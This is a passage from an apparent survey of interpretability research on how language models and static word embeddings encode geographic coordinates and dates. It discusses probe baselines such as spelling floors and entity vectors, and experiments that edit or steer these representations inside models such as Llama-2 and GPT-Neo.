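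Static embeddings are fixed word vectors that methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe learn from word statistics in text. "Paris" has the same vector in an article about France as in one about Paris, Texas. No network processes the sentence to produce these vectors, so anything a probe can recover from them is available without that processing.

### Maps drawn from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three American newspapers from the mid-1990s. This method counts how often each word appears in each paragraph, then compresses the counts, here to 300 numbers per word. They then arranged 50 large American cities on a plane so that cities with similar numbers lay close together.

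Although this procedure used no coordinates, the cities' positions on the plane correlated with their true longitudes at 0.29 to 0.61 and with their latitudes at 0.32 to 0.44, depending on the newspaper. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions had correlations of about 0.8. News stories often open with a city and its state, which might have produced the effect. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis using counts of how often cities appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of text, and found correlations of 0.36 and 0.32.

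Louwerse and Zwaan point out that this method of making a map can't distinguish the correct map from one with north and south reversed. Training on labelled examples solves this problem and makes the map much more accurate. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained a regression to predict facts about countries and cities from their Word2Vec vectors. For cities outside the training data, the similarity of two cities' vectors had a correlation of −0.45 with the distance between the cities. The distances between the positions predicted by the regression had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances.

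In the original vectors, German and Spanish cities were much too far apart, and cities within each country were slightly too close together. The regression corrected this, but it put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are, and moved Central American countries towards South America. It also predicted countries' telephone codes well, but not their numeric ISO codes. Telephone codes starting with 2 are mostly African and those starting with 3 or 4 are European, whereas ISO codes roughly follow alphabetical order. The regression found the region in the vectors and learned from its training labels which telephone codes go with it, so its success doesn't show that Word2Vec encodes the codes themselves.

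Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared Word2Vec with three early transformer families on 3,527 cities. They measured how much lower the error of linear probes was than that of probes trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for the larger version of BERT and 36% for GPT-2. Average errors for all the models were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, small enough to identify the continent but not much more. Barenholtz reports that Gurnee and Tegmark considered this study limited to a few hundred cities and small models, and that they did not test static embeddings on their own lists. The models were small, but the study used more cities than that.

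### Why word counts contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how a map can arise from word counts. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their separate frequencies. The theory starts from a table of scores for pairs of words:

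$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The score is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. Word2Vec learns vectors whose products approximately reproduce the table of these scores. If the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they keep only the table's strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors).

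Karkada and colleagues then assume that the score for two places or two dates depends only on the distance between them. A small example shows what follows. Suppose three towns lie in a row along a coast, and the score is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for the two towns at the ends:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest pattern in this table is roughly (1, 1.2, 1), which is nearly the same for every town and so contains little information about where they are. The second is (1, 0, −1), which gives the towns' order along the coast. The weakest, about (1, −1.7, 1), separates the middle town from the other two. The vectors can therefore contain the towns' positions even if the text never states them. Reversing the signs of the second pattern to (−1, 0, 1) would fit equally well, so a map made from word counts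 doesn't show which end of the coast is north.

With many places or dates, the patterns become waves. For the years of a few centuries, the slowest wave rises once from the beginning of the period to the end, and faster waves go up and down several times. In Wikipedia, the scores for pairs of years fall off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case the size of the $n$-th wave in the vectors is

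$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

where $k_n$ is the wave's frequency and $\sigma$ sets how far the association between dates extends. Slow waves are therefore the largest. They put things in roughly the right order, and faster waves add detail.

A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a straight scale of years or latitudes. With $r$ components, the share of variance that the best probe misses shrinks roughly as

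$$1 - R^2 \sim r^{-1/D}$$

where $D$ is 1 for dates and 2 for maps. Halving the missing share for a map thus takes about four times as many components. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that about a dozen components were enough for a rough order but accurate coordinates required many more.

For geography, Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns that the 48 contiguous American states should produce if the association between two states depended only on the distance between them. They compared these with the main patterns in static embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in a text embedding model and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. All showed similar gradual variation across the country. The match is qualitative. They chose the rate at which association falls with distance by eye, and left out the strongest pattern in Gemma 2 2B because it marked names with two tokens, such as New York.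 But the comparison used no probe, so the geography can't have come from a probe's training labels.

The map probably doesn't depend on direct mentions of neighbours either. Karkada and colleagues removed all information about which months occur together from the Wikipedia counts, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The order could be recovered from other words, since "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. They prove that when many words share a hidden variable such as the season, the main patterns grow with the number of words, so a few missing entries have little effect. They expect the same to hold for geography, but tested it only for months.

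The theory is exact only for static embeddings. Language models also adjust a word's representation to its context, so they can separate "May" the month from "may" the verb. Real text also departs from the assumption about distance. The two world wars put kinks in the curve of years because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. National borders presumably distort maps in a similar way, as they did for the German and Spanish cities. But a strong link can outweigh a border. Liétard and colleagues give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but often appear together in text because a bridge connects them.

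### Static embeddings on the Llama-2 lists

Barenholtz tested static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of world places and historical figures, using the same train-test split and the same kind of linear probe. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embeddings. The probes on Llama-2 did much better, but simple word associations accounted for about half the variance.

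Averaging ignores word order and can't distinguish two places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are still static, but Paris, Texas, and Paris, France, have separate ones. The table compares these vectors with two language models on the names that have an entity vector.

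| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

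On year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is within the margin of error. For places, Llama-2-7B has a clearly higher R² and less than a third of the median error. Pythia-2.8B has about the same R² as the entity vectors on coordinates, but half the median error. R² doesn't reflect this improvement because it squares the errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can cancel out many accurate predictions.

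The entity vectors had advantages that the language models did not. They came with the right place or person already identified, while a language model has to work this out from the name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. And the comparison leaves out the 11% of places and 37% of people that have no entity vector, which were harder for every representation. Barenholtz therefore treats the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the right referent is known.

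Llama-2's starting vectors, before its layers process them, predict location and dates about as well as static embeddings do. Averaged over all the tokens in a name, they gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. Any improvement on these scores comes from the layers, though some of their processing is probably needed just to identify which place or person the name refers to.

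Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with latitude or longitude, to see what information a probe could be using in static embeddings. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to American universities and cities. "Mozambican" and "dengue" were associated with the south. Words associated with the north included "theorem" and "xerox", which he doesn't try to interpret. Some of these correlations reached 0.45, but they come from a search through nearly 16,000 words, so they are illustrative but weak evidence. In a separate test, he removed the directions spanned by country names from the GloVe vectors. R² for latitude, originally 0.47, fell by only 0.095, compared with a drop of 0.032 when he removed matched random words instead, so the geographic information is spread over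 many kinds of words.

### Countries and continents again

A place's true country alone predicts its coordinates better than any of the models do, so the comparison depends largely on how well each representation identifies countries. Within continents, Llama-2-7B ordered places by latitude far better than GloVe (a correlation of 0.80 versus 0.33). But placing every town at its country's average position gave 0.92, so most of Llama-2's advantage at this scale could come from identifying the country.

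The entity vectors ordered places within countries even less well than Llama-2-7B did, with correlations of 0.25 for latitude and 0.11 for longitude. We would expect a weak order under Karkada and colleagues' theory, since the fast waves that distinguish nearby places are the smallest part of the vectors. The weak order therefore doesn't show that the vectors contain only country labels.

There is good evidence that Llama-2-7B encodes geographic detail that averaged word vectors lack. After Barenholtz removed the country information from the model's activations, a new probe could still order places within countries, with correlations of just over 0.5. He then also removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, while removing the same amount of variance along random directions left them at 0.54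 and 0.52. Word vectors therefore explain some of the order within countries, but most of it remains. The evidence would be stronger if the order also remained after removing what the entity vectors could predict, because they carry much richer associations.

Like the language models, static entity vectors failed on continents missing from the training data. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For the entity vectors, it was −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas missing, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

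The test is harder for longitude than for latitude because American longitudes lie almost entirely outside the range of the other continents. If the model stores places on a globe, a linear formula for longitude fitted to the other continents would fail in the Americas even if every stored position were correct. Predicting the three coordinates of a point on the globe would be a fairer test. Latitude has less of this problem, so the failure there is harder to attribute to the test. On dates, the language models did slightly better than the static vectors. With long periods missing, their R² stayed slightly above zero, while it was negative for all the static vectors tested.

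### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A comparison with static embeddings shows that a raw probe score can be hard to interpret, but doesn't provide a common scale. In *How High Is 0.6?*, from October 2026, Pranjal Garg proposes one with two reference points. The floor is the best score reachable from a restricted description of the input, which the researcher chooses to fit the question. The ceiling is the best score reachable from the full input. If $T$ is the quantity, $O$ the restricted description and $I$ the full input, they are

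$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each formula gives the share of the quantity's variance that the information can account for. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

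Headroom can disappear because the simple description already predicts the answer, which raises the floor, or because even the full input doesn't determine the answer, which lowers the ceiling. Garg shows why this matters with small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, where one can calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. When the studies became noisier, the R² of a probe for their total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and $U$ rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The data contained less information and the network captured about the same share of it, so the lower R² doesn't show that the network's encoding got worse.

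For Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, Garg used spelling as the restricted description. He counted every run of two to four characters in each name and trained several kinds of model to predict the place or date from the counts. Spelling can reveal a lot, since some names include a state and many New York names contain a borough or a number. The true ceiling is unknown because locating a place takes knowledge that isn't in its name, so Garg set the ceiling to 1.

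| List | Spelling floor (R²) | $U$, Llama-2-7B | $U$, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For world places and Llama-2-70B, the calculation is

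$$U = \frac{0.911 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = \frac{0.301}{0.39} \approx 0.77$$

Spelling accounts for two-thirds of the raw score, but the probe also recovers about three-quarters of what spelling leaves unexplained. For New York City, that share is (0.359 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.04. The spelling-only score of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so the largest model's score of 0.359 can't be distinguished from it.

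A ceiling of 1 may be too strict for New York, where a name might not contain enough information to determine the location. If the true ceiling were 0.5, $U$ for the largest model would be about 0.17. But a better method of predicting places from spelling would raise the floor and lower $U$. The comparison between the raw score and the floor is the safer result here because it doesn't depend on the ceiling.

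Songs, films and books show why each list needs its own floor. Llama-2-70B's raw score on them is close to its score on world places, but their spelling floor is only 0.16, so much more of the score must come from what the model has learned. Garg suggests the floor may be low because the split keeps each creator's works together.

In Othello, the ceiling is 1 because the list of moves determines the board. Garg tried three increasingly informed floors, none of which simulated flips. The first predicted whether a square was black, white or empty from only its position and the move number, with 62% accuracy. Adding information about the latest moves raised accuracy to 66%, and adding who had placed a disc on the square, and when, raised it to 80%. A linear probe for the same labels reached 74%, so its $U$ fell from 0.33 with the simplest floor to −0.30 with the richest. Compared with the richest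 floor, the probe gives no evidence that the network computes flips.

With squares labelled "mine" or "theirs", the floor for disc placement was 81%, and a linear probe reached 99%. The probe closed 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, and that gap is due entirely to flips. This is the cleanest case in the study because the floor leaves out only the computation being tested, which is working out the effects of flips. A floor for latitude can't isolate the computation this way because nobody can say exactly which computation a map of the Earth requires.

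### What the two baselines leave open

Barenholtz is more sceptical about world places than Garg, but their results don't conflict. The spelling floor shows that a place's name doesn't fully reveal its location, so the language model must add something it learned in training. The entity vectors show that fixed associations learned from other text could largely supply the same information.

Replacing the spelling floor in Garg's formula with the entity vectors' scores lowers $U$ for Llama-2-7B from 0.70 to about 0.5 for coordinates and from 0.46 to about 0.1 for year of death, so the conclusion depends considerably on the baseline. The entity vectors aren't strictly a floor, because they contain knowledge from Wikipedia that isn't in the name, and their scores cover only the names that have entity vectors.

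Averaged word vectors are a weak baseline. Spelling counts scored 0.61 on world places and 0.60 on historical figures, compared with at most 0.59 and 0.57 for the averages. The comparison slightly disadvantages the word vectors, which were tested only with linear probes and didn't cover every name. Still, spelling counts contain no information about the world except what the training labels supply, so outperforming averaged word vectors is a low standard. Combining spelling counts with entity vectors would give a more demanding baseline than either study used.

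One could accept all these results and still argue that a map learned from word statistics is a map. How the model acquired its encoding is a separate question from what the encoding contains. People also learn about most places without visiting them. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) makes a related argument about human cognition, reporting evidence that geographical maps don't strictly require spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. Karkada and colleagues' theory also supports this argument. If places appear together in text because they are close together on the Earth, then associations between their names contain some information about distance.

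The reply is right about origins, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack a map. But a set of associations isn't necessarily a map just because a probe can predict coordinates from it. Country labels, for example, would be a list of countries however the model had learned them. A map should also order places within countries and relate distant countries to each other, and the evidence for both is weaker than the overall scores suggest.

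Barenholtz proposes tests in which a place's location, or an event's date, differs from what the words around it would suggest. Invented places would work well, because no earlier text could have associated them with a region. For example, a researcher could tell a model that an invented town with a German name lies 300 kilometres north of Nairobi, or that Nairobi lies 300 kilometres north of the town. Both sentences contain the same words, so an average of static word vectors can't distinguish them. If a probe trained on real places put the town north of Nairobi in the first case and south of it in the second, fixed word associations couldn't explain the result. Researchers should also run these tests on larger models, since the largest that Barenholtz examined was Llama-2-7B.

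Even a perfect score on such a test would not show whether the model uses the encoded position when it answers a question. Studying static embeddings can't show this either, because they produce no answers that an intervention could change.

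## Changing place and date inside language models

To find out whether a language model uses its encoding of a place or date, researchers can change the encoding and check whether the model's answers change to match. In Othello-GPT, the rules of the game determine how the model's predictions should change after each edit to its encoding of the board. The expected result is less exact for cities and birth years, and researchers can more easily mistake a model damaged by the edit for one that uses the edited quantity. The evidence therefore depends heavily on a control, in which researchers make a comparable change unrelated to the quantity.

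### Single neurons for time and space

Gurnee and Tegmark made the smallest edits, in an appendix, by changing only the neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B that tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. Their prompts named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value throughout the prompt and repeated this for a range of values. The predicted decade changed in all three cases they show (one song, one film and one book), as it should if the model uses the neuron to date works.

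As a control, they did the same with the first nine neurons in the layer. A fairer comparison would have used neurons that strongly affect which digit comes next but whose activity doesn't vary with the date.

They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten words or symbols whose predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten came from descriptions of climate. Seven were codes in the Köppen system, which classifies climates by temperature and rainfall, and the probability the model gave the correct code fell by a factor of up to eight. For the other space neuron, five of the ten were the word "Europe", in phrases such as "the highest mountain in Europe".

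These lists suggest that the model uses the neurons for geography, but a neuron that marks a region would be just as likely to produce them as one that encodes a coordinate. The ten worst cases are also weak evidence of a neuron's usual role. For the time neuron that shifted the decades, only two of the ten were digits of a year, and six were from titles of songs or albums. The model may use the date to identify the album, or the neuron may have more to do with pop music than with time.

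### Moving cities towards and away from their true positions

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the positions of many cities in two older models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then adjusted each city's activation in small steps to move the probes' output towards or away from the city's true position, much as the first Othello study edited the board.

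In their first test, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Editing activations in earlier layers towards the city's true position raised the classifier's accuracy, editing them away from it lowered accuracy, and adding random noise made no difference. They also shifted GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but the country it ranked first stayed the same.

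The Tokyo result is encouraging because the scores moved towards the right part of the world, which damage alone would not explain. But the classifier isn't part of GPT-Neo, so its scores show that the edit reaches the last layer in a readable form, not whether GPT-Neo uses a city's position to choose words. The researchers also take the true coordinates from their own table, so edits towards them may add information the model never had.

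The second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and its district, then continued "is located in the country of". After layer 12, Chen and colleagues edited the activation at the end of the city's name, taking 80 steps in one direction or the other.

| Edit | Change in accuracy | Change in top-five accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.0018 | +0.0035 |
| Away from the true position | −0.496 | −0.698 |

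The edits away from the true position left both measures close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses spatial information, and suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already near its best. But if a drop of 0.496 brought accuracy almost to zero, GPT-Neo was right only about half the time before the edits. If it found a city's country by using an encoded position, correcting the position should have corrected many of the wrong answers, but it corrected about two in every thousand.

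The large drop has a simpler possible explanation, because the two edits can differ greatly in size. Consider a linear probe for one coordinate, trained on squared error. Each step changes the probe's error $e$ by a fixed proportion $c$, so after $t$ steps

$$e_t = (1-c)^t e_0 \quad\text{(towards)}, \qquad e_t = (1+c)^t e_0 \quad\text{(away)}.$$

Suppose the probe starts 5 degrees off and $c$ is 0.05. Taking 80 steps towards the true latitude reduces the error to less than 0.1 degrees, which moves the encoded latitude by about 5 degrees. Taking 80 steps away from it increases the error to nearly 250 degrees, though no two places on Earth differ by more than 180 degrees in latitude. An activation pushed that far may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so the model could fail at the question even if it doesn't use latitude.

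### Controls that would separate use from damage

Chen and colleagues report results with random noise only for the country classifier, not for the next-word test, where accuracy collapsed. The next-word test needed a comparison with random edits of the same length, like those in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models select the language of their answers.

Even a matched random direction is a fairly weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be almost perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. A harder test is to insert something that the model does use but that should produce a different answer. Beckmann and colleagues did this in the Manhattan network when they compared the intended intersection with randomly chosen real ones.

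The most useful comparison for GPT-Neo would be an edit of ordinary size that moves one city's position to another's. If the model uses position, moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires should make it name Argentina as Tokyo's country without changing its answers to questions unrelated to location. General damage from the edit would make it worse at everything without favouring Argentina.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls for a further test of whether a model relies on a match between its activations and the real map or only on a match with the statistics of words. The two structures differ in places. For example, text probably mentions Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit one structure or the other more closely and see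 which change improves performance more. Chen and colleagues adjusted only the fit with the map. The paper also argues that for a model trained only to predict text, better performance should mean making the likely next word more probable, even when that word makes the statement false. GPT-Neo is such a model, but Chen and colleagues scored it against the true country.

### Partial least squares and Karl Popper's birth year

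In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether larger edits produce larger answers. They studied six properties: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each, they asked a model about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", and saved the activation at the end of the name. They paired each activation with the model's own answer, true or not, because they wanted to predict what the model would say.

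They used partial least squares to find directions. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations and $y$ the list of answers, with the averages subtracted from both. The method has four steps.

1. Find the direction along which activations have the greatest covariance with the answers: $w_1 = X^\top y / \|X^\top y\|$.
2. Compute each name's score along it: $t_1 = Xw_1$.
3. Subtract from $X$ and $y$ everything that $t_1$ predicts linearly.
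4. Repeat to find further directions, then predict the answers from a weighted sum of the scores.

Covariance is high when a direction both correlates with the answers and accounts for a lot of the variation in the activations. Choosing directions by covariance therefore avoids the weakness of least-squares probes on directions with little variation. A ridge probe approaches the first direction chosen this way as its penalty grows without limit.

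In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, seven directions predicted year of birth with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was only 0.43. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers or replaced the activations with random ones, the method found nothing useful.

They then added multiples of a direction to the activations in five layers, about a third of the way through the network, at up to four tokens around the name. Without an edit, the model correctly answered that Popper was born in 1902. The table shows the model's answers after edits along two of the six directions they tried. They scaled the edits so that 1 and −1 mark the ends of the range.

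| Edit strength | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The first direction had the greatest covariance with the answers, but editing along it changed them less steadily than editing along the fifth. So here too, the best direction for decoding may not be the best for editing.

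The model's population answers changed in much larger jumps. For the German town of Zittau, the model answered 40,000 without an edit and 12,000 after the strongest negative edit. The first small step in the positive direction gave 10 million, and stronger edits gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The last two figures are roughly past populations of China and the world, so the model may have defaulted to numbers that are common in text. The answers are in the right order, but an edit this coarse can't set a town's population to a chosen value.

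Heinzerling and Inui measured the average effect as the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the model's answer, across 100 names they had not used to find the directions. The correlation was 0.84 for year of birth, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude is difficult for this measure because its values jump at the date line.

A rank correlation measures only the order of the answers, so it could be perfect even if an edit meant to add 50 years added 5 or 500. The paper also reports no edits along random directions, so the best evidence about whether the edits were specific comes from their effects on other properties.

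### Directions for large numbers in general

If a direction encodes year of birth, moving a model's activations along it should change the year of birth the model gives for Karl Popper. It might also change the year of death, since people rarely live past 100, but it shouldn't change the elevation the model gives for a town. Heinzerling and Inui therefore edited activations along each property's direction and asked the model about the other properties.

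| Model | Effect on the intended property | Effect on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller model, the side effects were almost as strong as the intended effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model uses one general encoding of small and large numbers for different properties, and turns it into a year, a height or a population depending on the question. The larger model may combine such a shared encoding with more specific ones.

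Some side effects reflect real relationships between quantities. The edit for year of birth affected year of death with a correlation of 0.68, as it should in a model that reasons about lifespans. Elevation and population are also related, because high places tend to have fewer people. But such relationships would have to be very strong and widespread to explain averages above 0.5.

A general direction for large numbers could also explain why elevation was the hardest property to decode but one of the easiest to edit. If the edit just pushes the model toward bigger numbers, it can work even if the model doesn't precisely encode a town's elevation.

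### Comparing two people or two cities

Questions that compare two things are a useful test because the answer contains no number. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B to compare people's birth dates, with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", and the latitudes of cities. They again used partial least squares, and added the first direction it found to the activation at the end of the second name. They then compared how often this changed the answer between yes and no with how often adding a random direction did.

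Edits for year of birth and year of death changed clearly more answers than random edits did, but only in about the first half of the layers. Edits for year of birth also worked in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The model evidently uses something along these directions for a task other than stating the year.

For latitude, the effect was barely larger than that of a random direction. This is weak evidence about whether the model uses latitude, because even with the best prompt it compared latitudes correctly only 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When the model was asked for a single city's latitude, its answers, rounded to whole degrees, were correct up to 72% of the time. It seems to store many latitudes but can't seem to compare them in one step.

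El-Shangiti and colleagues also counted changed answers equally in both directions, though giving Messi a later year of birth should turn some answers from no to yes and none from yes to no. An edit that merely disrupted the model could therefore score well. The random control makes this less likely, but checking the direction of each change would be a stronger test.

### Changing one fact about a city

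*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores methods on whether they can change one attribute of an entity inside Llama-2-7B without changing its other attributes. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

The edits are patches from one name to another. Suppose a researcher thinks that some part of the activation encodes the continent. They copy that part from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris. When asked for the continent of Paris, the model should now say Asia, but it should still say that people in Paris speak French. Huang and colleagues give two scores:

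- Cause is the share of cases in which the intended attribute takes the value from the source.
- Iso is the share of cases in which the other attributes keep their original values.

The overall score is the average of the two. Copying the whole activation can't score much above 50%, because it should transfer every attribute. The table gives the scores of several methods, averaged over all five kinds of entity.

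| Method for choosing what to copy | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Main directions of variation | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Trained to change the intended attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Also trained to preserve the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Directions trained on the outcome of the edit worked best, as they did for birth years in the work on ridge probes, but they were still far from perfect.

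For cities, some pairs of attributes were much harder to separate than others. Language and continent could change independently, but country and language could not, and neither could latitude and longitude. All five methods that learned from labels had difficulty with the same pairs. This is understandable for country and language, which are closely related in the world, but more surprising for latitude and longitude, because a city's latitude reveals little about its longitude.

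One possible explanation is that the model uses the same encoding of numbers for both coordinates, as the side effects in the smaller Llama 2 model suggest. Another is that it looks up both coordinates from the identity of the city, so a patch that changes the latitude to Tokyo's also changes the longitude. A third is that the model has a genuine map, but one made of the mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, which may encode position without a separate direction for north. Giving Bangkok the latitude of Oslo would then require an activation for a spot in the middle of Siberia, which a patch from Oslo would not supply.

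RAVEL can't distinguish these explanations, partly because it treats coordinates as labels and not as quantities. A linear classifier gave the right latitude for 18% of new cities and the right longitude for 13%, compared with 78% for country. But near misses counted as errors, and the classifier had to learn each value separately. Huang and colleagues also edited only the last token of each name, one layer at a time, so the model may represent the coordinates separately somewhere else. They did find that none of their methods could cleanly change a city's latitude without affecting its longitude.

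Methods have continued to work better on categories than on coordinates. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) reuses RAVEL's questions about country, continent and language but leaves out those about coordinates. It finds that methods can generally locate these three attributes and separate them.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised the whole answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

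Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers then traced which active features contributed to which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

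The second network only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the result by editing the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed Texas and activated California in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", the specific answer expected from this edit. Swaps with places that aren't American states also worked, but some needed stronger edits.

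The model used the category "Texas" as the intermediate step. A coordinate would have been a poor substitute for this question because some Texas cities are closer to another state's capital. El Paso, for example, is much closer to Santa Fe, the capital of New Mexico, than to Austin. The trace therefore shows that the model uses geographic knowledge, but not that it uses a map. The trace is also a selected example of the method succeeding. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does.

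### Curved paths in newer models

Most of the recent edits to dates and similar quantities use values that the prompt states or that follow from it by simple arithmetic. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days and months formed loops, while the ages and letters formed open curves.

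They then replaced the model's activation with points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line. On the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the values in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words unrelated to the question became more likely than any day. When the answers were ages, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with differences between the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

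This may matter for edits to places too. Tokyo and Buenos Aires are almost on opposite sides of the Earth. If a model stores cities on something like a globe, a straight path between them passes close to the centre, which doesn't correspond to any place. A straight edit might therefore fail even if the model uses the positions it stores. Nobody seems to have tried steering a city's representation along a curved surface in this way.

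The results for days and ages are less informative about stored facts, because Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, where the model's answer is probably almost fixed. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits at different depths in similar calculations with months, days and clock times. Edits based on the input had more effect in early layers, and edits based on the output in late ones. An edit along a "month" direction can therefore change the month in the question or the month in the answer, depending on the layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also patched activations along a helix of calendar years in Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompts stated the year.

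### Which quantities the models use

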